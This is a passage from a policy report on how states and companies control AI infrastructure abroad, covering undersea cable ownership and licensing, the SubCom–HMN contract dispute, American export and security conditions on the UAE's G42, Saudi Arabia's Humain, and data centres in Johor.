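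In a very similar American case, a grand jury investigating a possible antitrust offence demanded records in 1967 from First National City Bank, now Citibank, including records at its Frankfurt branch. The bank refused, arguing that disclosure would breach German bank secrecy and expose it to a lawsuit from its customer. The trial judge fined it $2,000 a day and ordered a vice-president to jail. The appeals court in New York upheld the ruling in 1968, giving weight to the fact that breaching German bank secrecy was not a crime and that the German government had not objected.

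A host country would have a better argument if it made disclosure a crime and objected formally, but it could still lose. In 2019, despite objections from the Chinese government, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation of North Korean finance. The case also shows that foreign ownership is a weak defence for a company with business to lose in the United States.

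Other countries' courts can be just as firm in demanding data held abroad. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order for the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce customer data stored outside Canada, despite a French law that forbids such disclosure except through official channels. OVHcloud contested the ruling. The court could issue the order despite OVHcloud's French ownership because the company had a Canadian subsidiary.

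In all these cases, the court that issued the demand also enforced it, and the company had to weigh one country's penalties against another's. Kenya could discourage Oracle from complying with American demands by fining it or refusing it government contracts. That would work only if Kenya found out about the demands, and an American court can forbid a provider to tell its customer about an order.

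Host countries have even less legal control over chips and models. Kenya can forbid Oracle to export data, but it cannot oblige Nvidia to ship chips or Anthropic to offer it a model. It could order a company with local staff or assets to keep serving a customer, as Nayara asked the Delhi court to do with Microsoft, but the company could comply only if its home state allowed it to.

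## What undersea cables add to the owner's power

People in most countries use AI models that run abroad, and they usually reach them over undersea cables. The companies that own the cables can refuse or redirect a connection, and some could copy the traffic. But these companies have almost no say over what people use AI for.

### From Nairobi to a model abroad

Suppose the ministry keeps its website in Nairobi but buys a managed model service that runs in France. When a citizen asks about a permit, the website encrypts the question and sends it over a Kenyan company's land fibre to Mombasa, on the coast. Terminal equipment there or farther inland turns the electrical signals into pulses of light for the cable. The underwater part, which engineers call the wet cable, runs up the Red Sea to Egypt. The route then crosses land to the Mediterranean and continues under the sea to France. More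 terminal equipment turns the light back into electrical signals, and land fibre takes them to the data centre. The question stays encrypted until it gets there, when the operator's software decrypts it and passes it to the model.

Different companies usually own the parts of a cable route. The land crossing in Egypt matters to nearly every cable between Asia and Europe. SEA-ME-WE 6, a new cable from Singapore to France, comes ashore at Ras Ghareb and returns to the sea at Port Said, according to Lightwave's *SubCom wins SEA-ME-WE 6 submarine cable installation contract*. Egypt therefore has power over traffic between countries that have no other connection with it.

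The terminal equipment used to be in the landing station near the beach, but it may now be in a data centre far inland. Cable owners also rent out "dark" fibre, which has no equipment attached. A company that rents it can install its own terminal equipment and run something close to a private cable without owning any of the undersea part. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, considers this equipment the most critical part of the system. *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft of the FCC's new rules, argues that in an emergency the equipment's owner can "view, control, or even stop" the traffic. A company that owns only the landing station or data centre around the equipment does not have that access. iXAfrica and Oracle divide control of a data centre in much the same way.

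| Part of the route | Usual owner | Power over the connection | What the owner could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet cable | A group of telecoms companies, or a large internet company | Sell, price or refuse capacity | Encrypted traffic, but only with tapping equipment |
| Landing station | Often a local telecoms company | Admit equipment, supply power | Very little without tampering |
| Terminal equipment | A cable owner or a renter of dark fibre | Route or stop the traffic it handles | Encrypted traffic, with its volume and timing |
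| Land route | National telecoms companies | Sell, price or refuse capacity | Encrypted traffic, with its volume and timing |
| Cloud region | The cloud operator | Accept or refuse the customer | The questions and answers |

### Who owns the cables

Until about a decade ago, groups of telephone companies owned most cable capacity and leased it to others, according to Staple's *The coming fight over big tech's subsea cables*. Such groups, called consortia, still own many cables. The SEA-ME-WE 6 consortium includes Singtel, Bharti Airtel, Telecom Egypt, Djibouti Telecom and Orange, along with Microsoft, according to Capacity's *SubCom confirms contract in force for SEA-ME-WE 6 cable* (2022). Members typically pay for a share of the cable and control the capacity that comes with it.

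Google's first cable investment was Unity, which entered service in 2010. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists more than 60 cables in which these four companies invest or hold large amounts of capacity, up from 20 in 2017.

A technology company can own a cable alone or share it with others, as two of the biggest cables around Africa show. Google owns Equiano, which runs from Portugal down the west coast to South Africa, with branches to countries including Nigeria and Namibia. Meta and seven telecoms companies, including Orange, Vodafone and China Mobile, jointly own 2Africa, which circles most of the continent. The US government could not close 2Africa by giving an order to Meta, nor could the Chinese government by giving one to China Mobile, because the other owners would keep their capacity.

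The four American companies used 74% of the world's international bandwidth in 2024, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography in Menas Associates (2025). They used 71% in 2022, when their share was 92% across the Atlantic but 31% between Europe and East Asia, according to TeleGeography's *Transport Networks Executive Summary* (2023). The 31% is probably a better guide to their power on routes past the Gulf and East Africa, though it is four years old and their newer cables may have raised it.

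These are shares of use, and a company can use a cable it doesn't own. Much of the traffic is internal, as the companies copy data between their own data centres. So the figures don't mean that three-quarters of Kenyans' chatbot questions travel on American cables. AI applications still account for less than 10% of international bandwidth, although they could take up about a third on some key routes by 2035, according to TelcoNews.

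The American companies depend on others once the traffic comes ashore. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era* reports that they are taking part in more than two-thirds of planned cables, but that telecoms companies still provide the long land routes and the final connection to users. For example, Google can bring a cable to Lagos, but it still needs a Nigerian company to reach most people there.

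### Refusing or redirecting a connection

A cable owner can refuse to sell capacity, charge a high price or disconnect a customer. Staple regards the big American companies' bandwidth as a potential national bargaining chip in the export of AI. This leverage would be weak in Kenya, where several cables with different owners come ashore, and stronger in an island state with a single cable. No cable owner appears to have publicly refused traffic because it came from an AI system.

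Owning capacity on many routes matters most when cables break. At 05:45 UTC on 6 September 2025, damage to several cables in the Red Sea began to slow traffic between Asia, the Middle East and Europe. The cables included SMW4, IMEWE and FALCON, and telecoms companies in the Emirates confirmed slower connections, according to Techzine's *Red Sea network cable snag causes Azure delays* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft links Red Sea cable cuts to global internet slowdown* (2025) put the affected traffic at around 17% of the world total. Gambrell's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) reported that the cause was not immediately clear and that the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked ships in the area, denied involvement.

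Microsoft's cloud kept running. The company sent Azure traffic over other routes and warned customers to expect longer delays on traffic that had previously crossed the Middle East, according to its notice, quoted in PPC Land (2025). Microsoft reported the next day that rerouting had resolved the problem, according to The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025), although Microsoft was still warning of delays that evening.

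Microsoft's notice gave no figure for the delay, but the effect of distance is easy to estimate. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so for each 1,000 kilometres of detour:

extra delay = 2 × 1,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.01 seconds

A detour of 10,000 kilometres each way would add only a tenth of a second to the round trip, which someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to answer would hardly notice. Crowding on the remaining cables can cause much longer delays. A small cloud company that rents capacity on one damaged cable would therefore suffer more than Microsoft, even if both ran the same model.

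Something similar happened in West Africa in March 2024, when four cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire at almost the same time and several countries lost much of their connectivity. Google's Equiano cable kept working, and customers with capacity on it could still send traffic through it. This gives African governments a good reason to welcome cables owned by American companies, whatever they think of American influence.

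People who own no part of a cable can also stop its traffic. In October 2026 a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards named seven cables under the Strait of Hormuz as targets, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'ın hedef gösterdiği Hürmüz'deki 7 internet kablosu bölgenin dijital kırılganlığını gündeme getirdi*. The following month a cable fault off Pakistan disrupted internet access there. The Pakistani company Transworld Associates was still investigating the cause when *Pakistan undersea cable fault causes internet failure near Strait of Hormuz* (Haslam, 2026) was published, so there is no good reason yet to blame Iran. About 30% of global internet traffic passes through Egypt and the Red Sea, according to *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (Cochrane, 2026). For a ministry in the region, the risk of damage to that route is probably a stronger reason to run a model in its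 own country than the risk that a cable owner will refuse its traffic.

### Intercepting the traffic

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how American and British intelligence agencies copied data from the links between Google's data centres. Google had encrypted users' connections to its services but not all of these internal links, and it then hurried to encrypt them. The agencies could copy this data without owning Google's network because they had access to a point on the route and could read the traffic.

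Nearly all requests to commercial AI services are now encrypted. Suppose the ministry's questions travel from Mombasa on PEACE, a cable owned by the Chinese group Hengtong, to an American operator's data centre in France. Hengtong could see that data were passing. With some effort, it could perhaps also tell that the ministry was exchanging data with that operator, how much and when. The American operator could read the questions but Hengtong could not, so a ministry worried about foreign readers should care much more about who runs the model than about who owns the cable.

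Encrypted traffic still leaks some information through packet sizes and timing, and the attack that McDonald and Bar Or tested on these could work on a cable too. The attack would be harder on the ministry's link to France if the ministry's server mixed many citizens' conversations in one connection. An intelligence agency could also store the encrypted traffic for years in the hope of decrypting it with a future quantum computer. This matters more for medical or security records than for questions about parking permits.

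Owning a cable is also only one way to access its traffic. A state can order companies on its territory to help tap a cable, whoever owns it, just as it can order a cloud operator to hand over stored data.

### Setting terms for what the traffic is for

A cable owner's contract may require customers to obey the law, but the owner has no practical way to enforce more specific rules about AI, because an encrypted question about a permit looks much like an encrypted request for malicious code.

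Cables affect usage policies and monitoring mainly by making some cloud regions more convenient than others. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* explains that most AI models answer requests in the cloud and that cloud companies choose new cables largely to connect their cloud regions. If the best connection from Mombasa leads to France, a Kenyan company may well put its service there and come under European law. If the connection to South Africa improves, the company may move the service there and come under South African law instead.

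Undersea cables add little to the owner's power when the service is a text chatbot. A question and its answer take up a few kilobytes, less than a small photograph, and the delay hardly matters, so a ministry in Nairobi could use a model in Singapore or Virginia without much trouble. Cable quality matters more for live voice translation, where delays disrupt conversation, and for analysing large video archives, which takes far more capacity.

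### Landing licences and supplier bans

A state can attach conditions to the cable landing licences it grants. According to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), the United States has done this under a 1921 law, and more than 90 cable systems now connect it to the world.

In August 2025 the FCC adopted the first full revision of its rules for licensing undersea cables since 2001. Under *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the FCC presumes it should refuse applications from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, Russia and Iran, and applications for cables that would land in one of those countries. A company needs a licence if it controls an American landing station, or if it holds at least 5% of a cable and uses the cable's American end. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours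 tighter controls, argues that important gaps remain.

On 25 June 2026 the FCC adopted a licence requirement for the owners and operators of terminal equipment. Most get the licence automatically, but companies controlled by a foreign adversary do not. The FCC also forbids cable owners to add major equipment from such companies. According to Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), the ban covers the main electronic components of the whole system. An American licence can therefore affect which equipment a telecoms company installs at a landing station in another country. The FCC made an exception for companies that repair the underwater cable, partly because few ships can do the work.

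Trusted applicants can skip a security review by several government departments if they meet ten standards. One is that the cable must not connect directly to a cable that a foreign adversary's company owns or that lands in an adversary's country. Another bars such companies from holding even small ownership stakes. The 2Africa consortium, which includes China Mobile, could not use this fast track for a cable to the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026) predicts that the rules will reward simple ownership and perhaps disadvantage cables with many partners. If so, they will favour Google and Meta over the consortia through which smaller countries' telecoms companies have usually taken part in cable projects.

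The FCC has been slower to bring the rules into force. Some of the 2026 rules took effect on 25 September, but the FCC (2026) set no date for many others, including the section on who must hold a licence.

Anthropic and the Department of Homeland Security supported licences for terminal equipment, while Microsoft opposed them and suggested that companies notify the FCC instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026) reports that an industry group, the International Connectivity Coalition, complained of technical errors in Anthropic's comments. AI companies now lobby over cables, but the conditions that came out of this process cover ownership, equipment and security, and none restricts what people may do with AI over a licensed cable.

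China does not appear to have published a matching ban on American suppliers, but it has other means of control. Under rules from 1989, companies need official approval for cable routes in Chinese waters, and in practice the large state telecoms companies run China's international gateways. *Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, accuses Washington of treating ordinary commercial purchases as security threats.

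### SubCom against HMN Tech

American licence conditions do not apply to SEA-ME-WE 6, a cable from Singapore to France, so Washington used other means to influence it. In mid-2020 the cable's consortium had verbally agreed to let the Chinese company HMN Tech, formerly Huawei Marine Networks, build it. HMN's bid of $500 million was about a third below that of its American rival SubCom, thanks to Chinese subsidies, according to Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project*, which drew on a Reuters investigation.

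The US government reportedly threatened sanctions. Most of the consortium's members were not American, but the threat was serious because American companies buy so much of the world's cable capacity, and a cable they could not lawfully use would have been worth much less. The Commerce Department put HMN on its export blacklist in December 2021, and in February 2022 SubCom (2022) and the consortium announced that SubCom's contract was in force. The contract was worth $600 million, and the G7 countries presented it as part of their infrastructure programme for poorer countries, according to gCaptain. China Mobile and China Telecom, which were to provide 20% of the funding, left the consortium.

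Four companies, SubCom, HMN, Japan's NEC and France's Alcatel Submarine Networks, have built about 98% of the world's undersea cables, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). A consortium that gives up HMN to keep its American customers has three large suppliers left and will probably pay more.

American officials feared that a Chinese builder of the SEA-ME-WE 6 cable could help Beijing spy on its traffic. A builder might hide something in the equipment or keep access through maintenance, but it would still have to get past the encryption, and after the handover the owners decide who may use the cable. Washington's pressure changed who built the cable and removed two Chinese owners. A hospital in Djibouti that uses Azure over the cable will have the same Microsoft usage policy and content filters as if the Chinese company HMN had built it.

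## The Gulf: American conditions on locally owned data centres

Washington changed who built the SEA-ME-WE 6 cable by threatening to cut it off from American customers. In the Gulf, it has used access to AI chips to change G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group that Americans do not control. G42 has scrapped its Huawei equipment, taken Microsoft as a shareholder and agreed to show American officials what happens to its chips. Its executives have since discussed selling a majority of the company to Americans.

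G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The group includes Khazna, which builds and leases out data centres, and Core42, which runs servers and sells cloud services. G42 can therefore be the site owner in one building and the operator in another.

### Huawei out, Microsoft in

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both American and Chinese partners. G42 sold its shares in three Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and removed Huawei and other Chinese hardware from its data centres. One G42 representative valued the discarded hardware at $1.7–2 billion, although the company admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had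 watched G42 remove Huawei equipment.

These accounts come from *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the country in late 2024. The Emirati embassy suggested some of the people they met, and they relied mostly on what they heard from officials and executives with an interest in the deal.

The researchers also had doubts about the break with China. Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that G42's shares in Chinese companies went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of Khazna in 2021, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covers work on e&'s data centres. The break seems real inside G42's data centres but much less clear in the rest of the UAE's technology sector.

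Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the two companies, drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2025) calls the agreement binding and says it covers the security of computers and buildings, compliance with export controls, the transfer of technology, data protection, know-your-customer checks and responsible AI. Both companies must meet or exceed American standards in these areas.

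The full text of the agreement between Microsoft and G42 does not appear to be public. The most specific terms come from press reports that CSIS summarises. According to these reports, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department also test the security of the data centres that Microsoft operates with G42. Outsiders cannot tell how the agreement defines surveillance, whether it restrains the UAE's own security services, or what happens after a breach. Because the agreement is between the companies, the US government would probably have to respond to a breach by withholding chips.

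Microsoft also runs its own cloud in the UAE. Under the Biden administration it obtained licences for chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In late 2024 Khazna was building three data centres for Microsoft, with a total capacity of 160 megawatts. Customers of these centres use Emirati-owned buildings but come under Microsoft's usage policy, filters and abuse monitoring, much as Oracle's customers in Nairobi will come under Oracle's.

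Core42 sells a "sovereign" service that runs on Microsoft's cloud and encrypts customers' data. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it could therefore comply with a foreign demand for data, such as an order under the American CLOUD Act, by handing over data that nobody could read. That protection depends on who holds the encryption keys.

### Showing Washington the chips

G42 also wanted chips for its own servers, which no American company would run. On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). In earlier discussions G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year.

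G42 keeps such chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as a secure computing system developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. The system restricts who can enter the rooms and log in to the machines, screens staff, records activity continuously and separates the regulated chips from other systems. The controls follow principles from a catalogue by NIST, the American standards agency. In April 2026 the US State Department described the system as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

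The "common operating picture" would also let American officials check on the chips after delivery. In its announcement, G42 promises to verify where its regulated chips are and who physically controls them, and to give a continuous view of their deployment and authorised use. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build the system. American policymakers could then confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of American export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and thought it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

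It may not exist yet. G42 announced an intention, and in April the State Department still described G42 and its American partners as "exploring" the idea.

G42 also plans "token-level tracking" of computing use, but does not define the phrase. A token could be a fragment of text that a model processes, or a kind of digital certificate. If G42 means the first, the system might count how much text its customers' models process. Nothing in the announcement suggests that American officials would read the text itself.

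G42 would give a foreign government some form of what any cloud operator knows about its customers. If an Indian company rented chips in Abu Dhabi to avoid American clouds, the US government might still be able to see its use of the chips.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS, the US export control agency, changed its export terms for the whole of the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* moves the UAE from two restricted country groups, one of which also includes Saudi Arabia and Yemen, to a group of close partners such as South Korea. BIS still requires a licence for AI chips unless the company receiving them and all their end users are on an approved list.

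| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Eligible military and other sensitive goods without a licence | Automatic expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications | No | – |
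| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

The approval covers government agencies but not state-owned corporations or the government's contractors. Companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

BIS currently enforces its licence requirement for an Emirati company in Dubai that is not on its list, but not for a similar Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia. The recipients that BIS names therefore benefit most.

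Unlike the American companies' approvals, those of G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, BIS says they will have to apply to stay on the list. It could then approve them again after weighing their compliance record and American interests.

The rule sets no security conditions for G42's chips. It does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment, the common operating picture or checks on the people who rent computing power. BIS keeps its general bans on particular users and uses, as well as the headquarters rule, but neither normally prevents a Chinese company from renting time on chips that G42 owns.

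### How American G42 would have to become

The rule does not define a "U.S. company". American investors could buy most of G42's shares, or G42 could move the business into a new company registered in the United States while Emiratis kept control. Either might satisfy the rule's wording, but they would have quite different effects on who runs the data centres.

On 15 July, soon after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Emirati officials reportedly promised Washington that Americans would own most of the company.

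On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of the report, they were considering either an American majority shareholder or a new American company, and had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment. Two days earlier, according to Century Financial's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*, Bloomberg had reported talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. No sale appears to have taken place by early December, four months before the deadline.

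A majority sale would change G42's access to chips, and the US government could also treat the company as a US national wherever it operated. A CLOUD Act demand would then no longer depend on whether G42 did enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction. Core42's promise to hand over only unreadable data would also look weaker if it held its customers' encryption keys. An Emirati ministry that chose Core42 to keep its records away from American courts might then prefer to hold the keys itself.

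Two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already hold stakes in G42. Those stakes did not give the US government a vote, or enough confidence to make the chip approval permanent. TNW regards American ownership as the one arrangement that needs no renewal. That is true under the current list, but BIS can amend the list at any time and could attach conditions to American companies too.

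### What the conditions cover

American officials have mainly asked where G42's chips are and whether Chinese users can access them. The conditions on surveillance, military use and the safety of AI models are much less extensive.

| Subject | Assurance Agreement of 2024 | Regulated Technology Environment and common operating picture | Rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and security of chips | Covered, in unpublished terms | Main purpose | Named recipients only |
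| Chinese users | Customer checks and export controls | Restricted access, with a view for American officials | Existing bans, but no limit on ordinary remote rental |
| Surveillance | Reported ban on using Microsoft's services or AI chips for it | Nothing announced | Nothing |
| Military use | Microsoft's permission reportedly needed to share technology with other governments or militaries | Nothing announced | UAE armed forces may buy AI chips directly |
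| Safety of AI models | "Responsible AI", without public details | Nothing announced | Nothing |

The restrictions G42 described to the CSIS researchers fit the same pattern. They include rules on physical and computer security, more than 100 controls from the NIST catalogue and thorough identity checks on customers. The closest to a rule about AI itself is extra attention to customers who train the most advanced models. The researchers found no evidence against the companies' claim that security at the site they toured matched normal American commercial practice, but doubted whether such practice would be enough against a determined foreign state.

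Suppose an Emirati security agency wants to search intercepted messages for critics of the government. If it used Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians would apply, though the company might not notice a breach, as the Israeli case showed. If it used chips that G42 bought for itself, it would face a similar ban only if the one in the 2024 agreement covers those chips, which nobody outside the two companies can check. If the agency bought its own chips under the July rule and ran an open-weight model, no American company would operate the system, and hardly any American conditions would apply to how the agency used the chips.

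Wired reported in January 2025 that the UAE's government and the firm DarkMatter had spent years hacking and monitoring journalists and human rights activists. After a scandal in 2019, DarkMatter was dissolved, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. A condition that keeps Chinese engineers out of G42's data centres does not protect people in Abu Dhabi from their own government.

A customer who uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud in Dubai gets both companies' safety controls. G42's chips can also run models with weak safeguards, and none of the published conditions requires G42 to add better ones. In February 2025 G42 and Microsoft founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with an Abu Dhabi university to promote standards. The foundation does research and writes frameworks, but customers don't have to follow them.

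The same division will matter at Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other American companies. G42 is paying for it, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. The plan is for one gigawatt of capacity on a campus that could reach five. Xiao said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring 200 megawatts into use. If American tenants run the servers, their usage policies will govern the service, while G42 supplies the building and the power. In any part that G42 runs for its own customers, G42's policies will have much more influence.

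### Humain, still under licence

The US Commerce Department approved chip purchases by Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on the same day as G42's. It authorised each company to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country. Saudi Arabia has no counterpart to the July rule, so Humain still needs licences to import advanced chips.

Humain had hoped for far more chips than the November approval allowed. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt Humain data centre. Nvidia was to supply several hundred thousand more within five years, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Humain also agreed with AMD, an Nvidia rival, to invest a combined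 $10 billion in data centres. Humain later advertised 600,000 chips over three years, and the November approval covered about 6% of that number.

At least some of the chips arrived in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. Humain's executives gave few specifics about the rest of their plans in a May 2026 podcast. The company may list its shares on a stock exchange, but the idea is at an early stage. Nobody appears to have asked Humain to become an American company.

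Humain's less favourable position may leave Washington with more control over it. Commerce can attach security and reporting requirements to each licence and refuse the next one if Humain breaks them. G42 now buys without a licence, so Commerce can't do this for its new chips and relies on the April deadline, its general export rules and whatever G42 has agreed to. Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably seek the same treatment as the UAE, and if they or other governments get it, more companies will be in G42's position.

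### For and against the bargain

BIS justifies the rule mainly by the UAE's value as a partner, citing its support in the 2026 war with Iran, its role as a hub for American business, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also argues that the UAE has a working export control system and that an American export control officer stationed there helps watch for smuggling. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China.

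Microsoft's case rests on the strictness of the safeguards and on competition with China. The company consulted members of Congress from both parties while drafting the Assurance Agreement. It also says the chips serve people in the UAE, where it estimates that 59.4% of people use generative AI, the highest share of any country. In private, its executives told the CSIS researchers that Chinese companies would have taken the business if Microsoft had not, and that customers who adopt American systems would find it hard to switch back. The researchers were sceptical of the second claim because G42 already buys chips from several suppliers and tries to make its services work on all of them.

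Emirati officials accept that the United States has a right to protect its technology, but have asked for rules that don't change with each president. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors. After the July rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

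Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the opposite case in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Commerce had used conditions in export licences to limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE. G42 no longer needs licences, so those limits lapse, and Chinese companies may find it easier to rent American chips there. They also fear that the weights of advanced models could become easier to steal, because the US government now has less information and less legal power. They argue that the UAE made no new security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

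The common operating picture would partly address this criticism by showing American officials who uses G42's chips. But the July rule does not require it, and G42 would have to agree to it. Until April 2027 G42 has a strong reason to cooperate, because it wants to stay on the list. If it has become an American company by then, the US government could regulate it directly, which might make up for the loss of licence conditions, but Commerce would still have to write rules on remote access. If G42 stays Emirati and BIS renews its approval anyway, the critics will have the stronger argument.

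Some members of Congress suspect that private money influenced the decisions. Four days before Trump's inauguration, officials and entities linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for almost half of it. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. When Democrats raised the investment at the February hearing, Helberg rejected the implication. He said it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the United States wanted to export AI chips. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the investment bought the approvals, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

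Both camps in Washington argue mostly about China, and much less about whether people in the UAE should have any protection against how their own government uses American chips.

### Missiles and a threatened tax

Licences and American shareholders do not protect data centres from attack. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in the first phase of the 2026 war, and Amazon's servers in both countries were offline from early March until at least late July, according to Just Security. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Satellite images suggest construction there has continued, though the war has almost certainly slowed it.

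Because of the damage, customers who wanted to stay with Amazon had to use its regions in other countries for their data and AI services. A company that had chosen the UAE region to keep its data under Emirati law would have had to accept another country's law or find another operator.

The war also makes the Gulf less attractive to investors. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite a model by two of them, which estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. They then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under these fairly mild assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. If American companies hold back, Gulf governments that still want the capacity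 will have to own and run more of it themselves.

President Trump may push in the same direction. At a news conference on 20 November 2026, he threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres, and said he would not allow a planned one in Finland. He admitted he had not yet discussed the tax with his staff. He gave no rate, date or list of companies, and no formal proposal appears to have followed.

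The politics behind Trump's tax threat are largely domestic. Republicans had just done badly in midterm elections in which many voters objected to data centres near their homes, and Trump was urging communities to accept them (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers*). The threat still adds to the risk for a pipeline of Gulf projects worth $153 billion (MEED, 2026, *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook*). An article in an Emirati newspaper suggested that it could help the region's own technology companies (Essaid, 2026, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*).

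The tax would work against the July rule, under which BIS is asking G42 to become an American company by April. G42's main business is building data centres in Abu Dhabi. If it sold itself to Americans, it could gain permanent access to American chips but then owe the tax on every hall it built to house them, unless the White House made an exception.

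## Southeast Asia: Chinese tenants in locally owned data centres

Until November 2026, the United States required far less of data-centre owners in Malaysia than of G42 in Abu Dhabi. A Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence and install them in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. It could then rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them. No American company ran the servers, and the Chinese tenant decided what to train on them. Since 19 November, most large rentals of this kind have required an American licence.

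### Why Johor grew

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has approved them sparingly since. In August 2026 it released a quota of 200 megawatts, far less than companies had applied for. Johor is less than a kilometre away at the narrowest point. Land there costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much and electricity about half, according to *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The Malaysian electricity company TNB also cut the approval time for grid connections to 12 months. Developers with Chinese backing use factory-made modules to finish a data centre in eight to 12 months, while American and European competitors take two to three years.

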